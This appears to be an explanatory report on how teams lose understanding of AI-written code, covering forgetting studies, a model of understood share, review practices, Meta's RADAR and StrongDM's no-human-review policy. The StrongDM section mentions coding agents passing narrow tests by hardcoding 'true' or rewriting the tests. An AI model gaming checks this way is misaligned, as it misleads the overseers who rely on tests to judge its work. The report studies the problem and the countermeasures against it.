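A team's loss of understanding would be easier to show if an organization had traced an outage to an AI-assisted change its own staff didn't understand. The best-known candidate is a series of failures on Amazon's retail website in March 2026, one of which lasted about six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that an internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a trend of incidents.

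Amazon disputes this interpretation. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the company says that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause was an engineer's action, not faulty AI-written code. The briefing note mentions new uses of AI for which safeguards weren't yet fully established, but that doesn't mean engineers failed to understand the system. The case shows that Amazon was worried about AI-assisted changes, but it is not a documented example of cognitive debt.

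### Did anyone ever understand the whole system?

One reply to these worries is that no one has ever understood all of a large software system. Storey accepts this, citing 1980s case studies in which no single developer understood the whole system. Developers have also long used libraries they didn't fully understand and copied solutions from the internet. Some practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' study also see cognitive debt as an old human problem that AI amplifies.

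A team can understand a system that no single member fully understands, as long as somebody understands each part. Suppose a system has 50 parts, and each of five developers understands 20 of them. Each understands only 40 percent of the system, but if their knowledge is spread evenly, every part has two people who can explain it. Then AI agents add ten parts that nobody studies. The share that each developer understands falls only from 40 to 33 percent, but no one can explain the ten new parts. If a typical change affects three parts picked at random, about 43 percent of changes will involve at least one that nobody understands.

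Before AI, teams also had parts of their systems that they couldn't explain, usually because the people who understood them had left. Naur called the extreme case program death. Someone had usually understood that code at first, but with AI-written code the gap in understanding can exist from the day of the merge, while everyone who approved the change still works there. In Storey's view, these gaps now accumulate faster and are harder to notice.

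A gap in understanding is less serious if a developer can close it quickly. The newcomers in Borg and colleagues' experiment changed AI-assisted code about as easily as other code, which suggests that people can often learn part of a system when they need to. Some practitioners fear a "cognitive meltdown", in which no human could understand a system in a reasonable time, but they offer no measured case of one. The more immediate risks are that a team has to learn an unfamiliar part during an outage, or needs to know the reason for a decision and nobody wrote it down.

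To show that AI has made the old problem worse, researchers would have to count the parts of a system that nobody on the team can explain, and repeat the count as the share of AI-written code grows. They would also have to question the team as a group, because Bodkin and colleagues are right that no one person can be expected to explain everything. Tavantzis and colleagues still leave valid measures of a team's understanding to future research.

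## Does understanding decay faster than the system changes?

If nobody learns anything new about a system, understanding of it shrinks faster than the code changes, because some people leave and the rest forget even code that stays the same. People do learn new code, so the outcome depends on whether they learn enough of it. Researchers haven't measured this for a whole system. In a simple model with invented values, understanding can hold up under moderate change, then drop once there are more changes than people have time to learn.

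### How fast developers forget code

Developers forgot their own code long before AI wrote any of it. Psychologists often describe forgetting with a curve that Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885:

R = e^(−t/s)

R is the share a person still remembers after t days, and s is the strength of the memory, measured in days. After s days, the person still remembers about 37 percent.

*Do You Remember This Source Code?* (Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this curve fits programmers. The researchers invited 722 developers from ten open-source projects and used answers from 60. Each developer named a file they had edited within the past year and, without looking at it, rated how well they still knew its purpose, use and structure. The researchers treated the ratings as percentages from 10 to 90 and combined them with the date of the last edit, taken from the project's history,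 to calculate each person's memory strength.

Among the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day, the median strength was 65 days. At that strength, a developer loses about 37 percent of what they knew in the first 30 days and half within 45 days. Across all 60 developers, the median was 90 days, because many had returned to their file. How well developers knew their file correlated strongly with the number of days on which they had edited it (0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1) and moderately with the share of its lines they had written (0.55).

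Following other developers' changes to the file more closely made no difference (0.04). Krüger and colleagues suspect that some participants only read the notifications. They didn't measure code review separately, but the result casts doubt on whether glancing at a colleague's change keeps anyone familiar with the code.

The 65-day figure probably overstates forgetting, since the formula assumes that everyone knew the whole file on the day they edited it. Suppose a developer who fixes one line in a long file understands 30 percent of the file that day and still understands 30 percent ten days later. The formula gives her a memory strength of about eight days, although she has forgotten nothing. People who edit a file only once are particularly likely to have understood only part of it to begin with.

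The ratings were also subjective. Krüger and Hebig, in *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, instead asked 17 experienced developers questions about their own systems and then checked the answers. The tasks included drawing the system's structure from memory, saying what three of its files were for, and naming the parameters of three methods. On average, the developers got 80 percent right. How accurately they answered the questions about the code did not correlate with how long ago they had last edited it.

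The 17 participants' recall depended more on the kind of knowledge. They were significantly better at saying what a file was for, which data it changed and whether it had design flaws than at recalling details of its methods, where average scores ranged from 55 to 75 percent. Their ratings of their own knowledge didn't clearly match their scores, but a group this small could have revealed only a strong relationship.

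Both studies can be right if people forget details within weeks but remember the code's purpose for much longer. But Krüger and Hebig's participants had an easier task, because most worked on small systems, often as the only developer, and they judged their answers together with the interviewer. Someone who once fixed a line in a large shared project has much less knowledge of it to retain.

A controlled experiment could distinguish forgetting code from never having understood it. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) proposes one in which two groups see the same code at different intervals. *Breaks and Code Quality* (2023) proposes to check whether code gets worse after its developers have been away from a project. Both papers are preregistered study plans and report no results.

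### When people leave

Krüger and colleagues questioned people who had recently worked on their projects, so the forgetting they measured doesn't include the knowledge lost when people leave. The size of that loss depends on how many others know the same things.

The team of five from the previous section has a system with 50 parts. Each developer understands 20 parts, and two people understand each part. If the knowledge is spread evenly, every pair of developers shares five parts. The first departure seems harmless because the remaining developers can still explain all 50 parts between them. When a second developer leaves, nobody on the team understands the five parts that only those two knew. When a third leaves, the number of parts nobody understands rises to 15.

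After the first departure, the remaining developers could study the parts of the code at risk, but that takes time they would otherwise spend on new changes. They have to deal with both turnover and a growing volume of code in the same working hours.

### Lehman's limit on growth

The idea that people's capacity to learn limits how fast a program can grow goes back to the 1970s, when the computer scientist M. M. Lehman and his colleagues studied successive releases of large programs. *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle* (Lehman, 1979) lists five laws of how such programs develop. According to the fifth, the conservation of familiarity, the amount of change per release stays constant on average.

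Lehman based this law on three systems. Their growth varied widely between releases, but a release with a lot of growth was usually followed by one with little or none. Releases that grew by more than about twice the average had many faults, poor performance, delays and extra costs.

Lehman's explanation was that everyone who works with a program has to relearn it after each release, even the people who built the release, because each of them worked on only a small part of it. They also have to understand each change alongside all the others, so he argued that the effort of learning a release grows at least with the square of its size. Going from ten changes to twenty, for example, raises the number of pairs that might affect each other from 45 to 190.

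Managers learn how much change people can absorb by exceeding that amount. Small releases go smoothly, so managers ask for more change in each one, until a release causes so much trouble that the next has to be spent fixing the problems. Over several releases, the amount of change settles near what people can absorb.

The evidence for a constant amount is thin. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, Lehman replied to critics that he had never derived the laws from statistical models, since he had at most about twenty data points. Neamtiu (2011) tested the laws on open-source programs and found support only for continuing change and continuing growth. *The evolution of the laws of software evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), a literature review, describes controversial studies about the laws' validity as common. Still, a limit on what each person can learn doesn't require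 releases of constant size, because a firm that keeps hiring could make ever larger releases with every developer at the limit.

AI tools weaken another of Lehman's assumptions. He wrote that "one cannot (should not?) implement without understanding". Developers who no longer understood their program made mistakes, which forced them to slow down. An AI agent can now write working code for a developer who doesn't understand the program, so the mistakes may appear much later. The firm that doubled its output per developer, for example, saw no rise in the share of reverts. If people's capacity to learn is unchanged but exceeding it no longer causes immediate problems, a system can outgrow its team's understanding for longer before anyone has a reason to stop.

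### An illustrative model

A small model can combine forgetting, departures and the limit on learning. Its values are invented to show how these three interact, so its percentages don't describe any real team.

- u is the share of the code that at least one person on the team understands.
- c is the share of the code that the team or its AI tools add or rewrite each month.
- d is the share of understood code that the team loses each month through forgetting and departures.
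- p is the share of the changed code that somebody comes to understand.

The understood share then changes at the rate

du/dt = pc − (c + d)u.

The first term is what people learn, and the second is what they lose. Rewriting reduces u by replacing some lines that people understood. Adding lines reduces u just as much by making the understood lines a smaller share of the whole, even though it doesn't remove any knowledge.

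Suppose a system has 100,000 lines, of which the team understands 45,000. Both c and d are 5 percent, and p is 90 percent. In one month the team rewrites 5,000 lines, including about 2,250 that somebody understood. It forgets another 2,250 and learns 4,500 of the 5,000 new ones. Gains and losses are equal, so u stays at 45 percent. Whatever its starting point, u settles at

u = pc / (c + d).

If nobody learns anything, p is zero, and understanding shrinks at the rate c + d while the original code disappears at the rate c. With both c and d at 5 percent, 55 percent of the original code remains after a year, but the team understands only 30 percent as much as it did at the start. For any d above zero, understanding decays faster than the code changes unless the team learns enough to keep up.

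Suppose the team has time to learn at most 6 percent of the system each month, or 6,000 lines, and call this capacity K. Suppose also that it never learns more than 90 percent of the changes, however few there are.

| Code changed per month (c) | Share of changes learned (p) | Understood share settles at (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 15% |
| 5% | 90% | 45% |
| 6.7% | 90% | 51% |
| 15% | 40% | 30% |
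| 30% | 20% | 17% |

When monthly code change rises from 5 to 15 percent, the share of the code a team understands falls gradually to 30 percent. In the first month, the team loses 6,750 lines it understood to rewriting, forgets another 2,250 and learns 6,000, for a net loss of 3,000. The losses then shrink, and the team is halfway to the new level after about three and a half months.

### Why understanding first rises

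The team with 6.7 percent change understands more than the team with 1 percent because when a team rewrites an average line, the chance that it understands that line goes from u to p. As long as people can learn 90 percent of the changes and know less than 90 percent of the system, each change raises average understanding.

That ends at 6.7 percent, where 90 percent of the changes equals the team's capacity of 6 percent of the system. Beyond that point, u falls because nobody has time to learn the additional changes, which still replace or dilute code that somebody knew.

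The low value at 1 percent resembles an old system that runs for years while everyone forgets how it works, but it is partly due to the model's assumption that developers learn code only when it changes. Real developers also read unchanged code to fix a fault or find out where a new rule belongs. Krüger and colleagues found that repeated edits go with better knowledge, which fits the rising values in the table, although people may also be given more work on files they already know well.

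### How much depends on the values

Bringing two of the assumptions closer to the older research changes the results considerably. The second column in the next table repeats the results above. The third uses the memory strength of 65 days from Krüger and colleagues, or a d of about 46 percent a month. The fourth keeps d at 5 percent but follows Lehman's argument that every change has to make sense alongside all the others. In that case, doubling the number of changes beyond the capacity limit doubles the effort for each one, so people learn half as many.

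| Code changed per month | Original values | Fast forgetting | Interacting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| 6.7% | 51% | 11% | 51% |
| 15% | 30% | 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 17% | 8% | 4% |

If people forget code quickly, the volume of change hardly matters, because they forget it long before anyone rewrites it. If understanding a file means remembering its details, teams probably never understood most of their code, so AI can't have taken much of that understanding away. If changes interact with one another, AI could do far more damage than the original values suggest.

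A d of 5 percent could be reasonable for a team, even if individuals forget much faster. Suppose three people each learned a piece of code once, and each has a 37 percent chance of having forgotten it after 30 days. If they forget independently, the chance that all three have forgotten it is 0.37³, or 5 percent. That chance rises to 22 percent after 60 days, so a constant 5 percent is realistic only if they keep returning to the code. For code that one developer accepted from an AI tool and nobody else read, the individual rate is the better estimate.

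### Where the model goes wrong

Teams mostly rewrite young code, but the equation treats all lines as equally likely to change. Suppose instead that all 5,000 monthly changes fall within the same 10,000 lines. Half of those lines change every month, yet the team understands 82 percent of them because it keeps learning the new versions. The other 90,000 lines don't change, and the team's understanding of them halves every 14 months. The team could feel well informed in its daily work but find that it no longer understands the older code when it has to change it.

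Some lines also matter more than others. At 15 percent change, the team in the model learns only 40 percent of what changes. That may be nearly everything it needs to know if the 40 percent covers the rules about prices and taxes, and the rest is tests and page layouts. But if people learn whatever is easiest to read, they could miss the only rule that costs customers money.

The model can overstate how much understanding a developer loses, because she can know a system's structure without knowing its current lines. When a colleague at the online shop moved the delivery rule to its own file, the developer who was on leave lost track of where the rule was, but what she knew about vouchers remained correct. The model would count all the rewritten lines as lost to her. It can also understate the loss. If a team changes one line so that prices include tax, hundreds of untouched lines now work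 with different numbers, and people who remember those lines perfectly will misunderstand what they do.

The limit K is a share of the system, so 6 percent means more lines as the system grows, but people don't learn any faster. Suppose AI tools add 15,000 lines a month, nobody rewrites any, and the team can learn 6,000 a month. After two years the system has 460,000 lines, and the team understands about 97,000 of them, or 21 percent. It will never understand more than 120,000, because at that point it forgets 6,000 a month, as many as it learns. The 30 percent in the first table is therefore too high for a system that grows instead of being rewritten.

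### Which values researchers have measured

| Term | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Change, c | How soon merged lines change, and how many lines people produce | The share of a whole system that changes each month |
| Loss, d | Developers' ratings and recall of their own files | Forgetting in teams, including departures |
| Learning, p | Review comments, and faults found in single methods | The share of real changes that somebody can explain later |
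| Capacity, K | Reviewers who wrote about as many commented reviews as before while requests multiplied | The limit itself |
| Understanding, u | Accounts from practitioners | Any measurement for a whole system |

Only c is easy to obtain. A team can count the lines it added or rewrote in a month and divide by the size of the system. Churn figures can't replace this ratio because they divide by new or changed lines, not the whole codebase.

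The other gaps are large enough to reverse the model's result. Suppose ten people work on a system of a million lines, each goes from producing 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700, like the median regular contributor in Bodkin and colleagues' study, and all their lines enter the system. Then c rises from 2.1 to 5.9 percent a month. With d at 5 percent and a capacity of 6 percent, the understood share rises from 27 to 49 percent. But if the ten were already learning at their limit of 1.9 percent of the system a month, the share falls from 27 to 17 percent.

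The same increase in code can therefore help or harm understanding, depending on whether people still have time to learn more. The review records suggest that it did harm, since comments per line fell about as fast as output grew, but comments are only a rough sign of what reviewers learned. The experiment with planted faults doesn't give a value for p either, because each participant worked on a single method and searched it soon afterwards.

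### Do people need to understand the lines?

Even if the understood share is falling, a team may not need to care. Programmers rarely read the machine code a compiler produces, and they use libraries without reading them. They rely on tests and on the interface, which specifies what the code needs and what it returns. If the same approach works for AI-written code, a team could stop reading it without losing anything important.

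Krüger and Hebig's interviews support part of this view. Few of the 17 developers thought it important to remember a method's parameters or what it returns, which anyone can look up. But more than 70 percent thought it important to remember what a file is for, which data it changes and whether its design has flaws. An interface may not reveal any of these. *To Memorize or to Document*, a survey of 37 participants, similarly found that developers considered some kinds of knowledge more important to memorize than others, though they wanted all of them documented.

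If knowing the purpose of the code is enough, the capacity problem nearly disappears. Suppose learning what a change is for takes a tenth as long as learning its lines. The model's team could then learn up to 60 percent of the system a month instead of 6. If 30 percent of the system changed each month, the team would understand the purpose of 77 percent of it, compared with only 17 percent of the lines.

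The comparison with compilers is imperfect because an instruction to an AI agent leaves a lot open, whereas a compiler translates a text that people can read and that already settles what the program should do. For example, "Free delivery from 50 euros" doesn't settle whether discount vouchers count towards the total, so the agent has to choose, and its choice may appear only in the code. A team could ignore the code if its instruction settled every such case, but somebody would still have to understand the instruction, which could become as long and as hard to follow as the program.

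Libraries also differ because somebody else usually maintains them. If a payment library fails, the shop's developers can report the fault to the people who wrote it, but they have to repair their own delivery code themselves. According to Oertel and colleagues, a focus group of 22 people run by van Heesch and colleagues described cognitive debt as the risk an organization takes when it accepts responsibility for parts of a system it doesn't fully understand.

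Tests help only when somebody has thought of the right case. Testing an order of exactly 50 euros would expose the shop's mistaken `>`, but somebody has to know that the boundary matters to think of that test.

So a team needs people who know what each part of its code is for and why it works the way it does, but it probably doesn't need anyone to remember most of the lines. Where a single character can change what customers pay, somebody should also have read the lines closely at least once. This is a lower standard than the model's u, and a team could meet it while u falls. But approving code after a quick look doesn't guarantee that the team meets even this standard.

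### Can AI explain the code when someone needs it?

A developer who can ask an AI tool about any function may not need to remember how the code works. In the model, forgetting would do little harm because she could relearn the code in minutes. The few participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who had the AI write code and then asked it questions about that code did very well on the quiz, so AI explanations can plausibly help people understand code.

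The benefit of AI explanations depends on how much faster people learn with them. If they double the team's capacity to 12 percent of the system a month, u settles at 60 percent when 15 percent of the code changes each month, compared with the 45 percent the team had at 5 percent change. At 30 percent change, u is only 34 percent, and people would have to learn about 2.6 times as fast as they did without AI to keep it at 45 percent. AI would therefore have to speed up learning roughly as much as it speeds up writing code, and experiments so far don't show that it does. Students who used Copilot finished more of their task but didn't understand the application better.

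People may also remember less when they expect a tool to store the information for them. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants, in which offloading part of a task to an external aid improved performance at first but worsened it in a surprise memory test. When participants had to use the aid but knew about the test, they remembered almost as well as the others. Using a tool therefore doesn't have to weaken memory if people have a reason to learn, but a developer who can always ask again may not have one.

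An explanation of the code also can't include reasons that nobody recorded, such as the sales department's request to leave out vouchers. And the reviewer has to know what to ask. If he has never heard of the vouchers, he can get a correct answer to every question he asks and still approve the change without learning that they matter.

For routine questions about what code does, asking an AI tool may be better than relying on memory, because the tool reads the current version rather than recalling an old one. Asking the tool is a weaker substitute for memory when a developer has to decide whether the code should do something else.

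### Is short-lived code worth knowing?

The last objection is that learning code makes little sense if somebody will soon replace it. In the model, a person's knowledge of a line is useful until the line changes or the person forgets it. If d, the monthly rate of forgetting, is 5 percent, that knowledge stays useful for an average of ten months when 5 percent of lines change each month, but for less than three months when 30 percent do. Suppose a developer takes ten minutes to learn a function, and knowing it saves her two minutes a month. At the slower rate of change she saves 20 minutes, which is more than she spent learning it. At the faster rate she saves less than six, so learning the function wasn't worth the time.

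This argument works well for a prototype or a script that runs once. A team that understood every line of its experiments would be wasting time, and some of the fall in u would come from sensible choices about what to ignore.

The argument applies to less code than it seems to, because most merged code isn't short-lived. In Rahman and colleagues' data, three quarters of the lines written by people were unchanged at least four months after being merged, and code from most agents lasted about as long or longer. Nobody can be sure which lines will last when they are merged. A rule added to the shop as a trial may stay for years because nobody remembers that it was a trial.

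When code changes often, people also need their knowledge of it more often. If the delivery rule changes every month, somebody has to decide each time what the new version should do and whether it fits the rest of the shop. Knowing the function might then save an hour a month instead of two minutes, and someone who spent ten minutes learning it would recover that time within weeks.

The effects of a program can also outlast its code. The shop's mistaken `>` was in use for only four days, but every customer whose order came to exactly 50 euros during that time paid too much. To refund them, somebody has to know how the deleted line worked.

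## Which practices preserve understanding, and what do they cost?

A team can make changes more slowly, help people understand more of them, or reduce the number that anyone has to understand. Developers recommend all three kinds of practice, but mostly based on opinion. The best-measured practice, sorting changes by risk, saves reviewers time, but its creators didn't measure how it affects people's knowledge of the code.

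Newman and colleagues asked developers which practices against review problems they had used or seen others use, and which two had helped most.

| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Chosen by those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors tell reviewers what the change is for | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
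| Authors request review only once a change is ready | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Managers assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Authors say how they made the change and how well they understand it | 18% | 10% | 56% |
| The team holds training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% | 83% |

The last column is the third divided by the second, so it is approximate. It is fairer to rare practices, such as training, but probably overrates them a little, because someone who had seen only two practices could choose only from those two. All the answers are about help with review, which is not quite the same as help with understanding.

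### Smaller and fewer changes

A reviewer who can read a whole change in one sitting is more likely to see how its parts fit together. For this reason, one practitioner never generates more code than they can review in a sitting, according to writing collected by Tavantzis and colleagues.

Splitting a 600-line change into six requests of 100 lines leaves the reviewer with just as much code to read, and the reviewer also has to work out how the six requests depend on each other. If the online shop's developer changes the delivery fee in one request and the link to the accounting program in another, each may look correct even though together they produce wrong accounts.

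A team can slow the pace of changes by limiting work in progress, the number of changes it has started but not finished. Suppose the team reviews ten changes a day and 40 are waiting, so a new one waits about four days. If the team allows only 20 to wait, the delay falls to two days, and a developer who wants to add a 21st has to help review one first.

The limit halves the team's output if the team could write 20 requests a day with AI but can review only ten. It also fails if people approve requests just to make room, since approving a request without comment frees a place as quickly as reading it carefully does.

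### Recording the reasons

One practitioner advises authors to record four things before merging a change: the problem it solves, why they chose this approach, the unusual cases they know about, and the alternatives they considered. For the shop's free delivery for members, one line would have been enough: "Trial until December, agreed with the sales department."

If such a note takes five minutes, a developer who opens 44 requests a month, the average at the firm where output doubled, spends less than four hours a month on notes. That is little time compared with looking for someone who remembers a meeting from last year. But neither Newman and colleagues nor Tavantzis and colleagues measured how much time such notes save or how much understanding they preserve.

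Letting an AI tool write the note can defeat its purpose, because the tool can describe the code but has no information about December unless somebody provides it. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions leave out the reasons. In the survey, however, 47 percent said that descriptions lacking context had become rarer, while 20 percent said they had become more common. One explanation is that AI tools now write descriptions where authors used to write none.

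According to one interviewee, agents also sometimes follow a recorded decision more strictly than anyone intended, which creates extra work. People may ignore documentation even when it is good, as the second team did with Naur's compiler.

### Explaining a change before merging it

Practitioners use the term "comprehension gate" for a requirement that developers explain code before merging it. Someone who has to explain code often discovers what they don't know about it. If the shop's developer can't say why her delivery rule leaves out vouchers, she can ask the sales department before the merge.

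Proposed checks on whether developers understand AI-generated code vary in strictness. One author wants at least one person to understand each AI-generated change fully before customers use it. Another expects the developer to explain the normal case, the ways the code can fail, and the reason for the approach. A third proposes an agent that quizzes developers about its code and blocks the commit until they can explain it. Tavantzis and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a missing explanation as something to fill in, rather than as grounds for rejecting the change.

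This takes more time than writing a note because it involves two people. A ten-minute conversation about each of 44 requests adds up to nearly 15 hours a month per developer, counting both people's time. If only one request in five needs a conversation, the total falls to about three hours, so a busy team has to choose which changes to discuss.

The evidence for these gates is indirect. Tavantzis and colleagues collected proposals but didn't measure their effects. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who asked for explanations scored well, but they had chosen to ask, so asking may not be why they did well. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. That experiment wasn't about software, but its result makes it plausible that a developer who expects questions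 will read more carefully.

A gate fails if the author recites an AI-written explanation or uses one agent to answer another agent's quiz. It can also fail if managers turn the results into personal scores, since people then have a reason to hide what they don't know. Tavantzis and colleagues therefore recommend measuring comprehension only for the whole team and keeping it out of performance reviews.

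Self-review, which respondents most often chose as helpful, takes less effort. One engineering manager asks everyone to run the team's AI reviewer before opening a request, then runs it again to check that they did. Running it first removes small faults before a colleague spends time on them, but the manager's check doesn't show whether the author understood the code.

### Letting AI explain the code

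Of the respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey who described how they use AI in code review, 79 percent used it to help them understand pull requests. Interviewees did this mostly for large changes and unfamiliar code. AI can explain a change in seconds, but someone has to check the explanation, and 28 percent of respondents said that AI feedback was hard or slow to verify at least half the time.

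One practitioner calls generated explanations a useful starting point but warns that they can't replace "the team deciding what it believes". Tavantzis and colleagues take this to mean that a plausible explanation may leave no lasting understanding, because people don't necessarily learn as much from reading an answer as from working it out. For example, a reviewer can follow an explanation of the delivery rule, approve the rule, and be unable to explain it a week later.

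The explanation can also be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. If the reviewer asks why vouchers don't count, the AI may give the plausible answer that customers would otherwise get two discounts at once, even if the sales department had a different reason.

Practitioners suggest ways to make developers do some of the thinking themselves. A developer can guess the answer before asking the AI, have it quiz her, or ask it to argue against its own solution. Two developers can also retype a complicated generated function together and discuss it as they go, which is slow and takes both people's time. These methods are consistent with the experiments in which active users understood more. But Newman and colleagues' respondents, who had remedies for the other main problems with AI review, offered no useful remedy for relying on AI too much.

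### Sorting changes by risk

When people can't read every change, they can still read the ones most likely to do harm. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, the system Meta uses to do this. In one year, the average change at Meta doubled in length and the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent, so lines per developer roughly tripled. Meanwhile, reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within a day.

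RADAR decides in several steps whether a change can skip the usual review:

1. It checks where the change comes from. An AI agent's saved instructions qualify only if changes made with them caused no production incident in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. A daily limit for each set of instructions keeps agents from flooding the system.
2. Fixed rules exclude some code, such as open-source code and code covered by financial reporting law.
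3. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5 percent of changes qualify if a person wrote them. For an agent's trusted instructions, the limit is the safest 50 percent.
4. A language model reads the code. It approves only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as formatting or removing unused code, and if it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or more.
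5. An agent's approved change merges after a delay in which a person can still object. A person's change can merge at once, with a colleague reading it afterwards, or with no human review at all if it meets stricter criteria.

Changes made by a program skip the AI review as well if the program always makes the same kind of edit and staff have vetted it.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. Their median review time was 35 percent shorter than that of changes people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. They may mean other changes took several times as long.

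The low incident rate shows mainly that RADAR picks safe changes. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. If 100,000 changes cause 100 incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes cause 60 and the other 90,000 cause 40, so the incident rate is more than 13 times as high in the flagged group even if nobody reviews any changes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't causal. To find out whether human review would have prevented further incidents, Meta would have to randomly assign some eligible changes to human review and compare the results.

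Developers may also need to know about a change that is unlikely to cause an incident. RADAR's AI reviewer treats refactoring as safe, so a change that moves the shop's delivery rule to its own file could merge without anyone reading it. Developers would then look for the rule in the wrong place. A team that wants to preserve understanding would need to announce such moves, even if nobody has to approve them.

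Reviewers who sort changes themselves used to read less closely when a reliable colleague had written the code. But one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said every change now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the author wrote or checked. Practitioners suggest sorting by what the code does instead, and keeping people closely involved in code for logins, payments, deleting data and changing databases. The time saved elsewhere helps only if people spend it on this code, and Adams and colleagues didn't measure whether they do.

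### Forbidding human review

StrongDM, a security software company, goes much further. Its three-person AI team, founded in July 2025, forbids people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), the company's technology chief and the team's leader, explains the reasons in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*.

McCarthy writes that earlier AI models piled up errors over long tasks until the program collapsed. From late 2024, he saw a new version of Claude improve programs over long runs instead. The team began with a hunch that if agents can keep correcting their own work, a person who reads every line mostly slows them down, and it wanted to see how far it could get.

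Ordinary tests weren't enough, because an agent can pass a narrow test by writing code that always returns "true", or by rewriting the test. The team therefore writes scenarios describing what a user wants to do, and often keeps them outside the codebase. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build copies of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack and Google Docs.

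The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), he compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive but effective. He found it notable that the software manages user permissions, since security software is the last place he would expect unreviewed AI code.

The policy works only if somebody can describe everything important in advance, because scenarios, like tests, cover only the cases their writers thought of. A high satisfaction score can also hide a fault that affects the same customers every time. If five of 1,000 simulated orders come to exactly 50 euros and all five fail because the shop's code uses `>` instead of `>=`, satisfaction is still 99.5 percent.

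The AI judge must also detect mistakes the coding agent missed, though both may misread an instruction in the same way. The copied services must behave like the real ones. According to StrongDM's *Factory*, a website about the project, people still specify what the software should do and correct the system as a whole. They must therefore either find out what is wrong without reading the code or rely on agents to tell them.

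The policy is expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month and says the approach would interest him far less at that price. McCarthy gives no rates of faults or outages, so it is unclear how much reliability the spending buys.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM's policy inverts the way we assign responsibility for software, and that regulation isn't ready for this. The Debian project and OWASP, a software security organization, take the opposite position. Newman and colleagues report that both groups' guidelines require human review of every pull request.

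### Comprehension audits

The practices so far leave a team to judge its own understanding. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed that independent auditors test that understanding, starting in the leading AI laboratories. They want laboratories to commit in advance to stopping work that their staff can't explain.

An audit covers a contribution, meaning a piece of work with a single purpose, such as a new dataset or an experiment and its conclusions. It may include hundreds of commits. The audit has five main steps:

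1. Selection. Auditors follow the laboratory's work and choose contributions at random, by importance, or because there are signs that people paid little attention. They prepare questions without telling the people responsible.
2. Short notice. The auditors then schedule a meeting too soon for anyone to make up for a serious lack of understanding. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold.
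3. Oral questioning. For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. They have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
4. Grading. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect, and one critical gap is enough to fail. Nobody has to explain why an AI model behaves as it does if the whole field doesn't know.
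5. Consequences. After a failure, the laboratory pauses the release of everything that depends on the contribution until the auditors confirm that the gap has closed. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its permission to release and has to withdraw affected releases. Contributors can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in force meanwhile.

Individuals face no punishment for a failure. The audit also gives remaining staff time to learn what a departed expert knew. Bodkin and colleagues consider two months reasonable for an important system.

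Auditors don't need to examine everything to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. To catch at least one failure with probability D, the auditors therefore need

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f).

With f at 25 percent and D at 99 percent, this is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01, which rounds up to 17 audits.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of catching one | For 90% | For 99% |
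|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they miss half, the number of audits needed rises from 17 to 35. They also have to sample work from the whole laboratory. Suppose one team in four understands none of its work and the others understand all of theirs. If the auditors spend the quarter with one randomly chosen team, their chance of finding the problem is 25 percent, however many audits they do.

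Seventeen passes wouldn't prove that failures are rare either. If 16 percent of contributions would fail, all 17 audited contributions would still pass about one time in twenty. A single failure wouldn't show how common failures are, since 17 audits have a 58 percent chance of catching at least one even if only 5 percent of contributions would fail.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the auditors' initial training. That is about 45 hours of auditing for each contribution, and the auditors have to be experts in the field. A firm like the online shop could hardly manage this, but it could use a simpler check that one practitioner suggests. Every quarter, the firm picks the files that changed most, sees which ones AI wrote, and asks whether two engineers can explain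 each. For 20 files, at 15 minutes per engineer per file, that takes ten hours of the engineers' time.

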